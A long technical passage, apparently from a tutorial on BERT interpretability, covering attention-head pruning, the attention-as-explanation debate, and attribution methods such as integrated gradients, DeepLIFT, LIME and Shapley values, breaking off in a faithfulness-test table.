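Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, extended the importance score to BERT's 12 feed-forward blocks. They fine-tuned BERT-base on nine GLUE tasks, five times each, with different random starting weights for the new output layer. At each step they removed 10% of the heads and one feed-forward block, as long as the model kept at least 90% of the full model's performance. When they could no longer remove both within that limit, they tried removing only heads, and then only blocks.

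For a given task, different heads mostly survived pruning in different runs, which suggests that the task did not depend on knowledge stored in particular heads. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, was between 0.15 and 0.32. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so BERT could lose any of them about equally well. Similar tasks also did not consistently share more surviving heads than dissimilar tasks. For example, the heads that survived for one paraphrase task overlapped less with those for another paraphrase task than with those for natural language inference.

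For each task, a few heads and blocks survived all five runs. On most tasks, these parts made up 10% to 26% of the model's weights, and using them alone lowered performance by about 10 points on average.

Prasanna and colleagues then checked whether the attention patterns of these heads could reflect linguistic knowledge. Kovaleva and colleagues had sorted attention patterns into five types. Four are simple: attention to special tokens and punctuation, attention to neighbouring words, a mixture of those two, and attention spread evenly across a sentence. Only the fifth type, which is irregular, seemed likely to reflect relations such as the one between a verb and its subject. Surviving every run had almost no correlation with having an irregular pattern (r = 0.015). The correlation was still only 0.025 when Prasanna and colleagues accounted for the size of the vectors that each head combines.

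This test is crude, since an irregular pattern may have no linguistic meaning, and several heads might encode a relation together. In *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article about the study in The Gradient, Rogers discusses two explanations for why the set of surviving parts is unstable. Most parts of BERT may be redundant, or the importance scores may be too insensitive to detect how they differ.

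### Training the surviving parts alone

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a smaller one that can match its performance when trained alone. Prasanna and colleagues tested this on BERT by resetting the parts left after pruning to their pretrained weights and fine-tuning them without the rest. These parts came close to the full model's performance, but on most tasks a random selection of the same size did nearly as well.

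Even a network built from the discarded parts averaged 0.67 across the nine tasks, about the same as an older recurrent network (0.66). A pruned BERT of the same size with random starting weights averaged 0.52, so the discarded parts still contained something useful from pretraining. However, pruning usually kept more than half the model, so the researchers had to add some of the kept parts to the discarded ones to build a network as large as the kept one.

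The choice of what to remove matters much more for individual weights. Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base, removed the 10% of remaining weights closest to zero, reset the others to their pretrained values, and repeated these steps. They then trained the resulting network on the task. The table compares its accuracy with that of the full model and two controls.

| Network | Natural language inference (70% removed) | Sentiment (60% removed) | Masked words (70% removed) |
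|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT-base | 82.4 | 92.1 | 63.5 |
| Smallest weights removed | 82.6 | 91.9 | 63.2 |
| Randomly chosen weights removed | 67.5 | 83.1 | 32.3 |
| Smallest weights removed, the rest randomised | 61.0 | 80.2 | 14.4 |

Most of these smaller networks did not transfer fully to other tasks. The exception was the network found on masked-word prediction, BERT's original task. When Chen and colleagues trained it on each of the other tasks, it did at least as well as an equally small network found on that task. Masked-word prediction therefore seems to need weights that are useful for many other tasks. But researchers do not know what individual weights do, so they cannot tell which knowledge the surviving weights support.

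### Why a translation model gave a different result

In a translation model, the surviving heads had much clearer functions. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the 48 heads in the part of the model that processes the English source text. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

L = L_translation + λ Σ_i P(gate i is open)

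A larger λ closes more gates. On one English–Russian dataset, the model needed only 10 of the 48 heads to stay within 0.15 points of its original BLEU score, a measure of translation quality.

Voita and colleagues had already identified positional heads, which attend to an adjacent word, and syntactic heads, which link words such as a verb and its object. These specialised heads were the last to be removed. In a model for translating film subtitles, every function they had identified was still present when only 17 heads remained.

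This does not directly contradict the results for BERT. As Rogers points out in The Gradient, the two studies used different architectures and different methods of pruning and interpreting heads. The tasks differed too. A model translating into Russian has to make verbs agree with their subjects, while many GLUE tasks may not require such detailed syntax.

Voita and colleagues also trained the model while pruning it, so the remaining heads could take on new functions. Some positional heads began to track syntactic relations. Prasanna and colleagues did no retraining when they identified the heads that remained after pruning, so those heads could not adapt.

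The studies also define a meaningful function differently. Voita and colleagues counted attention to an adjacent word as a specialised function, while Prasanna and colleagues did not consider it potentially linguistic. On most tasks, such attention made up 30% to 40% of the patterns in BERT's most stable heads, after accounting for the size of the vectors. Some of these heads might have qualified as positional in Voita and colleagues' translation study, so part of the disagreement may be about definitions.

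### A removable head may still be in use

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes removing a head as a test of whether the model needs it. But a model can use a head that it does not need. Suppose two heads both carry to [MASK] the information that "boy" is singular, and either is enough for BERT to choose "opens". Removing either head alone would have no effect, so testing them separately would suggest that BERT uses neither, even though BERT could not reliably choose "opens" with both removed.

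*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another transformer. Removing each of four heads on its own reduced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.83, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.60. These losses add up to about 0.37, but removing all four heads together reduced accuracy by 0.69, to 0.15. Removing four other heads from the same layer did not reduce accuracy.

Different kinds of components can also compensate for each other. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, BERT needed 22% of them to keep 90% of its performance, but it needed 49% when they pruned feed-forward blocks as well. The intact blocks had evidently made many heads dispensable, so a head's importance depends on which other parts are present.

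Newer work on BERT-type models also suggests redundancy. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, removed the six most influential heads from a classifier based on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by only about 0.01. They suspect that other parts of the model compensated but did not test this.

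*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the semantic-role one on Geneformer, a model of gene activity, and adds a control that Kovaleva and colleagues lacked. Removing the 50 heads whose attention best matched known regulatory links between genes had no significant effect on the model's predictions. Removing 20 random heads, as a control, lowered performance slightly but significantly, from 0.704 to 0.697. This makes it less likely that the test was too insensitive to detect damage, although other parts of the model could still duplicate the regulatory information.

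### Blocking a route that many heads share

If many heads carry the same information, researchers can block attention between two groups of tokens instead of removing individual heads, as Lasri and colleagues did for agreement. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) used both approaches on a model built on ModernBERT, a newer encoder. The model chooses between answers that each have a short name and a description. When the researchers attached the names to the wrong descriptions, one fine-tuned version chose the answer with the correct name over the one with the correct description on 66.9% of questions.

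No single head changed this shortcut by more than 8.8 points. But preventing the token that the model uses to score each answer from attending to that answer's name, in layers 14 to 17 of 28, reduced the shortcut to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. Removing heads one by one would not have shown how much the model depended on this attention.

Khan and colleagues also trained a version with shuffled names, which followed the name only about 11% of the time. When they blocked its attention to the descriptions, this rose to 56–58%. The model still processed the names, but the descriptions usually had more influence on its answers. The study tested only one architecture on synthetic questions, so the result does not establish that BERT behaves the same way.

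### Retraining and faulty removal

A network retrained after pruning may solve the task differently from the original model, which is the same problem as in CausaLM. In the translation model, for example, positional heads took on syntactic functions. The BERT experiments that prune without retraining therefore provide more direct evidence about what a given fine-tuned copy needs.

A loss of accuracy can also be misleading if the head was removed incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the common programming error of deleting a head's supposed share of the attention output after the layer has mixed all the heads together. On a copying task, scores from this faulty removal barely correlated with those from correct removal (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Michel and colleagues avoided this error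 because their switches act on each head separately. The 2026 paper also recommends comparing the chosen heads with matched control heads.

### Average accuracy and single predictions

Most pruning results are averages over a test set, which can hide changes in individual predictions. Suppose BERT answers 840 of 1,000 questions correctly. If removing a head makes 30 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, accuracy stays at 84% even though 60 answers have changed. BERT might also need a head only for a rare construction, such as a sentence with an attractor, in which case removing it would barely affect the average.

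A head that matters on average may be irrelevant to a particular prediction. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025) gives an example from GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word. On one prompt, removing a head that was important across many contexts had almost no effect, while removing a control head made the prediction clearly worse.

To test whether BERT needed a head for one prediction, researchers have to run the same input with and without that head and compare the probabilities. For "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", they would measure how much removing the head changes BERT's preference for "opens" over "open". A large change would be evidence that the head contributed to this prediction. If the preference stayed the same, the head might still carry relevant information that another head also supplies.

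## Methods that score input words by their influence

Attribution methods estimate how much each input word contributed to a prediction. Some use attention weights, some use gradients, and some use the change in BERT's output when a word is missing. These quantities measure different things, so two methods can differ on how much a word contributed even if neither contains an error.

Gradient and perturbation methods measure how much each input word influences a single number, f(x), where *x* is the input. For a masked verb, a researcher could choose p(opens), the probability BERT gives "opens", or the difference log p(opens) − log p(open). "Door" could score highly for p(opens) but should matter much less for the difference, which compares two forms of the same verb. For a fine-tuned classifier, f(x) is usually the score or probability of the predicted label.

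### Raw attention weights

The scores that need the least extra computation are the attention weights, which BERT already computes to make its prediction. If the average attention weight from [MASK] to "boy" across the heads in a layer is 0.3, then "boy" scores 0.3. Using these weights as scores assumes that a token with a large weight has a large effect on the output, which is not true of BERT's separator token.

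Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, recorded BERT-base's attention weights on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Most passages were 128 tokens long and contained two [SEP] tokens, which together would receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half.

Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function does not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and in that head, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Another possible explanation is that [SEP] gathers a summary of the text for other tokens to read, but at the [SEP] positions, heads gave more than 90% of their attention to [SEP] tokens, so they gathered little from the rest of the text.

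"What Does BERT Look At?" calculates the gradient for each attention weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter BERT's word-prediction loss. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, the gradients for attention to [SEP] are very small. Attending slightly more or less to [SEP] therefore makes little difference to BERT's output. The test does not cover large changes, such as moving all the attention from [SEP] to other tokens, which might matter more.

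Clark and colleagues also found heads whose largest weights follow particular grammatical relations. In the head for direct objects, the largest weight fell on the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. No single head did well on syntax as a whole. These results describe what the weights encode, but disabling a head with a recognisable pattern may not affect accuracy, as the pruning experiments on semantic roles showed.

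### The debate over attention as explanation

The best-known dispute about attention concerns recurrent networks, an older kind of network than BERT. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer near the output. They argued that if attention weights explained a prediction, the weights should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

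Jain and Wallace found that word rankings based on attention agreed only weakly with rankings based on gradients or on the effect of leaving out each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across their datasets, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving out words. Agreement with gradients was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer.

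Different attention weights could also produce the same prediction. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed alternative weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the network still output 0.01, a clearly negative score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed this output by a median of only 0.006.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the evidence about rankings but reject the argument from alternative weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing only the attention weights breaks the connection that might have made the original ones informative. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Even if a second set of weights explains a prediction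 equally well, the first may still be a valid explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether these networks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. This barely affected the classification of news articles (F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so that dataset could not be used to settle the dispute. On hospital records of patients who might have diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

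Another test used the attention weights in a simple classifier that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored an F1 of 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. On one medical dataset, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the original ones (0.932 and 0.931).

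Neither study tested BERT. BERT's layers mix information between tokens, so a large weight on the position of "boy" is not necessarily a large weight on "boy" itself. The objection that a large weight need not mean a large effect also still applies, and newer work raises it too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a large language model that was told not to use a certain word. The model's attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when it used the word anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it. The paper describes attention as a signal of where information is routed, which does not directly show whether the model uses that information.

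*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate relied mainly on experiments, and that later researchers found that attention's value as an explanation depends on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova's argument that researchers need not worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods already measure the importance of inputs.

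### Correcting the weights with vector norms

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector before adding the results together, so a token's contribution also depends on the length of its vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore score the contribution of token *j* to token *i* as

score_ij = ‖α_ij v_j W_O‖ = α_ij ‖v_j W_O‖

Here v_j is the value vector of token *j*, and W_O is the matrix that turns a head's 64 numbers back into 768. The double bars mean a vector's length, or norm. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and "boy" a weight of 0.2, but their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 4. The scores are then 0.4 for [SEP] and 0.8 for "boy", so "boy" ranks higher despite its lower weight.

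Kobayashi and colleagues applied this method to BERT-base, using Wikipedia text that Clark and colleagues had collected. They found that [SEP] contributed little, because its vectors tend to be short where its attention weights are large. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for other tokens. This result supports the suggestion that attention to [SEP] adds almost nothing, and unlike the gradient test, it does not depend on small changes to the attention weights.

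The lengths also showed that BERT's heads take less from common words. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity was almost uncorrelated with the attention weights (0.06).

A vector's length does not indicate its direction, though. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, or a vector can point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. The correction also covers only one head or one layer at a time, whereas a prediction depends on all 12 layers.

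### Following words through all the layers

To score the original words, a method has to trace how their information mixes from layer to layer. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, does this by multiplying the layers' attention weights. Suppose "with" gives "boy" a weight of 0.4 in layer 1, and [MASK] gives "with" a weight of 0.5 in layer 2. The route from "boy" through "with" to [MASK] then has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Rollout adds up the weights of all such routes and accounts for each layer adding its result to the vector it received.

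Rollout inherits the problems of raw weights, so two later methods, GlobEnc and ALTI, replace the weights with scores based on vectors before combining the layers. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) point out that both methods still ignore the feed-forward blocks and the final classification layer, and that both reduce each vector to a single number before passing it on, which discards its direction.

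DecompX keeps the vectors. It writes the representation of token *i* as a sum of parts, one for each input token *k*:

x_i = Σ_k x_{i⇐k}

DecompX splits each token's vector into parts, one for each input token. At the input, the vector for "boy" comes entirely from "boy". An attention head adds up weighted vectors, so DecompX can apply the same weights to each part separately. If the vector for "with" contains a part from "boy" and [MASK] attends to "with", what reaches [MASK] from that part is still labelled as coming from "boy". DecompX also divides the network's constant terms among the parts so that they still add up to the full vector.

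Feed-forward blocks are harder to divide because they are nonlinear. DecompX calculates the ratio of each unit's output to its input and multiplies each token's part of the input by that ratio. For example, if a unit receives 3 from "boy" and −1 from "keys", its total input is 2. If its output is 1, the ratio is 0.5 and the parts become 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. DecompX continues through the classification layer to give each input token a positive or negative contribution to each label, and these contributions add up to the label's score.

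This made a difference in a natural language inference example that Modarressi and colleagues examined. GlobEnc and ALTI highlighted the words "or bolted", although the model had predicted that the first sentence implied the second. DecompX indicated that these words mattered for the contradiction label instead. On fine-tuned BERT-base, DecompX also did better than GlobEnc, ALTI and two gradient methods in tests that mask the highest-scoring words.

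DecompX divides a nonlinear unit's output in proportion to its inputs, but this is a convention, and other divisions would add up to the same total. DecompX also treats the attention weights as given, so its scores leave out a word's influence on where a head attends. In "The boy with the keys", for example, the word "with" may help a head attend to "boy" instead of "keys".

*FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses GlobEnc and DecompX to score the tokens in a prompt in order to shorten prompts for large language models. The scores measure each token's influence on the encoder that produced them, so a low-scoring token could still matter to the larger model.

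### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient methods start from the output and calculate how it would respond to a small change in the input. Let e_i be the input vector of token *i*, with 768 numbers. The gradient-times-input score is

GI_i = Σ_d e_id · ∂f/∂e_id

where *d* runs over the 768 numbers. This estimates how much f(x) would fall if e_i shrank to zero, assuming that f(x) kept changing at its present rate. Michel and colleagues used the same approximation to rank attention heads. A positive score means that the word supports the prediction, and a negative score means that it counts against it. Some researchers use the length of the gradient vector instead, which loses this distinction. Modarressi and colleagues cite a comparison of several ways to turn gradients into scores, none of which was consistently the best.

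The assumption of a constant rate fails when the output has levelled off. If several words already make BERT almost certain of "opens", slightly strengthening "boy" hardly changes p(opens), so the gradient for "boy" is close to zero, even though the word may have been important in making BERT certain.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with this. The method compares the input *x* with a baseline x′, which is meant to contain no information, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

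IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt

Here *i* stands for a single number in the input, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its 768 numbers. The network receives the baseline when *t* = 0 and the real text when *t* = 1. Researchers replace the integral with an average over a limited number of steps. Modarressi and colleagues used a step size of 0.1.

The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in the output:

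Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

If log p(opens) − log p(open) is 4 for the sentence and 0 for the baseline, the integrated gradients scores of all the tokens add up to 4. Scores from gradient times input may not add up to 4. Integrated gradients also give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal parts differ.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the original claim that integrated gradients are the only method to satisfy certain requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that every such proof first fixes the class of methods considered and the path from the baseline to the input. The proofs therefore do not establish that a straight path is the right choice for BERT. Most points along that path mix a baseline vector with a word vector and match no word in BERT's vocabulary, but BERT's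 behaviour on these unfamiliar inputs still affects the scores.

### DeepLIFT and a study of question answering

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, which it calls a reference, but it avoids following a path. It runs the network on both and records how much each unit's activation differs. For a nonlinear unit with one input, it calculates

multiplier = (change in output) / (change in input)

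DeepLIFT then combines these multipliers, working back from the output to the input. As with integrated gradients, the contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) stresses that DeepLIFT can assign importance where the gradient is zero and needs only one backward pass. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes it as an efficient approximation of Shapley values, a perturbation method.

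Unlike integrated gradients, DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. This is a practical concern for BERT because its attention heads multiply queries by keys and attention weights by values. When both factors in a product differ from their reference values, there is more than one way to divide the resulting change between them, so the scores can depend on how a programmer adapted the method.

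Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019), in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, had to adapt DeepLIFT for BERT. They applied it to a copy of BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which the model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph or recognise that the paragraph does not contain one. They calculated a score for every token at every layer, using the model's most probable first and last words of the answer as the outputs to explain.

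Arkhangelskaia and Dutta use the example question "when did beyonce start becoming popular?", whose answer is "late 1990s". In the first layers, separator tokens scored highest, followed by punctuation and words in the text. "Beyonce" scored highly up to layer 4, stopped scoring highly from layer 5, and did so again in the last layers. At the output, only the answer words scored highly. They interpret this as a search for the answer followed by a check against the question, and compare the process to human reasoning.

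The evidence cannot support that interpretation because it consists of coloured text for one question, with no summary statistics or comparison with an untrained model. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta mention clustering the results to find general patterns but report no clusters. The result at the output was also largely predictable, because a BERT model for this task uses each token's own final representation to score that token as the start or end of the answer.

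The model may still use the name "beyonce" despite its low scores from layer 5, because information about the name may have moved to other tokens, as grammatical number does in the experiments by Lasri and colleagues. To test whether the proposed check against the question takes place, a researcher could alter the representations that supposedly carry it in the last layers and see whether the answer changes, over many questions. Without such a test, researchers can at most use the coloured text to form hypotheses.

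### Deletion, LIME and Shapley values

Perturbation methods change the input and observe what happens to the output. The simplest is deletion, which removes one word at a time:

φ_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Deletion needs only one extra run of BERT per word and no access to its gradients. Its main weakness is that it tests each word only while all the others are present, so it can miss redundant words, just as removing one attention head at a time can miss redundant heads.

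LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes random groups of words instead. It records f(x) for each altered text and fits a linear model to the results:

f(z) ≈ w₀ + Σ_i w_i z_i

Here z_i is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight w_i is the word's score. Texts more similar to the original count more in the fit. LIME therefore assumes that words have separate effects that add up, at least for similar texts. A linear model cannot represent "not" reversing the meaning of "good". The scores also depend on which altered texts LIME randomly draws and how it measures similarity.

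Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. For words, the method starts from an empty text and adds the words one by one in every possible order. A word's score is its average effect on f(x) at the moment it joins:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

In this formula, *S* is any set of the other words, |S| is its size, and *n* is the total number of words. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for the baseline.

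An exact Shapley calculation needs a version of the sentence for every combination of visible words, so the number of versions doubles with each added word. "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" has seven visible words and needs 2⁷ = 128 versions. A text with 30 visible words would need more than a billion, so researchers usually use a sample of the versions. Modarressi and colleagues left LIME and Shapley-based methods out of their comparison because an earlier study had found them inefficient and unreliable.

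Scoring each word separately also doesn't show how words jointly affect the prediction. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) therefore examines methods that score pairs of words. The simplest removes both words together and measures the change in the output. Others extend Shapley values to groups of words or calculate how the gradient for one word changes as the other word changes.

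### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the perturbation methods all need a substitute for a missing word, but BERT has no input that simply means "no word here". Deleting the word also causes problems, because it shifts the words after it to new positions and may leave an ungrammatical sentence.

A common baseline is a vector of zeros, which Zhao and Aletras (2023) used for both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on BERT in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. No token has this vector, so BERT may respond to it unpredictably.

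[MASK] is a more familiar replacement because BERT was pretrained with it. But BERT learned to infer the missing word. If [MASK] replaces "boy" in "The boy who has the keys", BERT can still infer from "has" that the subject is singular, so a low score for "boy" might mean only that the context gives the same information. A classifier may also have been fine-tuned without any [MASK] tokens.

The [PAD] token extends short texts so that BERT can process them together with longer ones. BERT normally blocks attention to [PAD], so a [PAD] that other tokens can attend to is unlike BERT's usual input too.

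Jumelet and Zuidema compared two baselines, a zero vector and the padding token, on a copy of RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable English. They measured how strongly each method linked a word to its parent in the syntax tree, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better baseline depended on the method. Padding scored higher than zeros when they removed pairs of words (0.757 against 0.702), but lower with a method based on Shapley values (0.668 against 0.746). A high score means that a method's links match the syntax tree, which RoBERTa may not rely on to make its judgements.

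A baseline can also be a different word. Jumelet and Zuidema tested this on a small network they had trained to recognise correctly nested brackets. Removing pairs of brackets scored 0.684 when they replaced the brackets with zeros, and a perfect 1.000 when they replaced each bracket with one of the other type, which kept the structure intact. For BERT, the baseline for a sentence containing "boy" could be the same sentence with "boys" instead. Only that token differs, so integrated gradients assign the entire change in f(x) to it. This measures the effect of switching "boy" to the plural, whereas a baseline of zeros would mix the effect of number with everything else "boy" contributes.

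### How one word affects the prediction of another

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, used [MASK] to measure how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's prediction of every other word. In "The boy with the keys opens the door", they would first mask "opens" and record BERT's final representation at that position. They would then mask "boy" as well and record the representation again. The impact of word *j* on word *i* is the distance between the two:

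impact(i, j) = d(H_i with i masked, H_i with i and j masked)

H_i is the representation at the position of word *i*. Wu and colleagues tried two measures of distance, the Euclidean distance between the two vectors and the fall in the probability of the original word. Repeating the procedure for all pairs of words gives a table of impacts, from which a standard algorithm can build a syntax tree.

They compared these trees with trees based on expert annotation and counted how many words had the correct parent.

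| Method | Short newspaper sentences | More varied sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, distance between vectors | 58.6% | 41.7% |
| BERT, fall in probability | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| Always choosing the next word | 49.5% | 35.0% |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9% | 10.2% |

All the methods received the correct root of each tree. Since nobody trained a probe, the syntax in these trees cannot come from one that learned the task. However, the best version scored only 7 to 9 points higher than always choosing the next word, and Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the relations it found were simple and local. Some apparent errors were differences of convention, such as treating "on" instead of "Sunday" as the main word in "on Sunday".

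The probability measure is closer to what BERT predicts, but it recovered less syntax and did slightly worse than the next-word rule on the more varied sentences. One possible explanation is that masking a related word changes parts of the representation that matter little for the prediction. Another is that measuring one word's probability misses changes in the probabilities of other words.

We also can't tell from a large impact which knowledge BERT used. In a sentence about "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", "media" and "transitions" affected each other far more than "on" and "transitions" did. Wu and colleagues connect this with the phrase's structure, in which "media" and "transitions" belong more closely together. But "media" also has a more specific meaning than "on", so it could be a better clue to the missing word regardless of the structure.

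### Two redundant cues

A small example makes the differences between the methods exact. In "The author that admires the teachers [MASK] happy", both "author" and "admires" indicate a singular subject. Let *a* be 1 if the first cue is present and 0 if it is missing, let *b* do the same for the second, and suppose that either cue is enough:

f = min(1, a + b)

With both cues present, f is 1. With the baseline a = b = 0, it is 0.

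- **Deletion:** Removing the first cue leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0. The second cue also scores 0.
- **Gradient times input:** At a = b = 1, the sum is 2 and f has levelled off at 1. A small change in either cue has no effect, so both gradients and both scores are 0.
- **Integrated gradients:** On the straight path from the baseline, both cues equal *t* and f = min(1, 2t). The gradient for each cue is 1 until *t* reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each scores 0.5.
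- **Shapley values:** Whichever cue arrives first raises f from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

DeepLIFT gives the same scores as the last two methods. The sum a + b rises by 2 while f rises by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 and each cue scores 0.5. LIME also gives 0.5 if all four combinations of the cues count equally, but its scores approach 0 as it gives less weight to the text with neither cue. Attention weights could take almost any values, since f alone does not determine how a network distributes its attention.

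None of these answers is a mistake. Deletion correctly indicates that the output would survive the loss of either cue. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit for the whole rise from 0 to 1, so their scores cannot both be zero. But a score of 0.5 does not reveal that the cues are redundant. Suppose instead that the output needs both cues, so f = max(0, a + b − 1):

| Method | Score per cue if either is enough | Score per cue if both are needed |
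|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deletion and gradient times input can distinguish these two cases, unlike integrated gradients and Shapley values. In the second case, however, the deletion scores add up to 2 although the output changed by only 1, because deletion gives each cue full credit for the same change.

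Even methods that divide the same total can divide it differently. If the second cue is twice as strong, so that f = min(1, a + 2b), either cue alone still brings f to 1. Shapley values remain at 0.5 each, because whichever cue is added first raises f from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give 1/3 to the first cue and 2/3 to the second, because the second contributes twice as much before f reaches 1.

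BERT may use the subject's number even if "author" has a deletion score near zero, because the singular verb "admires" may also indicate that number. Removing both words and checking whether BERT still prefers "is" to "are" would test this, as long as whatever replaces them does not affect BERT in other ways.

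## Testing whether the scores match what BERT used

One attribution method can give a word the highest score in a sentence while another gives it the lowest. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four methods to a BERT model's prediction for a film review sentence containing the name "eastwood". The name scored highest of all the words by gradient length, in the middle with integrated gradients, and lowest with gradient times input and LIME. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good or bad reviews could not have used these scores to tell whether it did.

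One sentence does not show how often this happens in BERT. Jain and Wallace found only weak agreement between attention and other scores in recurrent networks. Zhao and Aletras cite later studies in which methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. A developer who wants to know which words the model relied on therefore has to choose between methods.

### Faithful scores and plausible scores

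An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if it agrees with what people expect. To measure plausibility, researchers usually ask people to highlight the words that justify the correct label and then check whether those words have high scores.

The words people highlight show why a label is correct, but the model may have predicted it for a different reason. Bastings and colleagues cite BERT classifiers that largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Faithful scores for such a model would rank the rating highest. Scores that ranked a word like "dull" highest might agree better with the human highlights, but they would hide the model's dependence on the rating.

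In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) measured both qualities on natural language inference. For plausibility, they compared scores from fine-tuned BERT-base with human highlights. For faithfulness, they gave multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-R, the same sentences in English and four other languages. They reasoned that a faithful method should give a word and its translation similar scores.

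The most plausible methods, including the length of the gradient, were not the most faithful by this test. The clearest mismatch was a method that scores a word by the size of its activations in one layer. Its scores had the second-highest correlation across languages, at 0.70, but it scored only 0.44 on plausibility, compared with 0.65 for the best methods. The two measurements used different models, so the comparison is rough.

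The same result shows a weakness in the translation test, because giving similar scores to similar inputs is not enough to make a method faithful. Activation sizes do not depend on which label the model predicts, so they cannot explain why it predicted one label instead of another.

The correlation also depended on how Zaman and Belinkov combined the 768 numbers for each word. Gradient times input had the highest correlation of all, 0.72, when they took the length of the vector of 768 products, but 0.06 when they averaged the products.

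### Removing the words with the highest scores

Most tests of faithfulness erase words. If the top-scoring words mattered to the prediction, removing them should change it more than removing random words would. Two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = p(label | text) − p(label | text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(label | text) − p(label | top words only)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the label it predicted for the full text. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as good results.

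Suppose a classifier gives "a dull and lifeless film" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Method A ranks "dull" and "lifeless" highest, and method B ranks "dull" and "film" highest.

| | Top words | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
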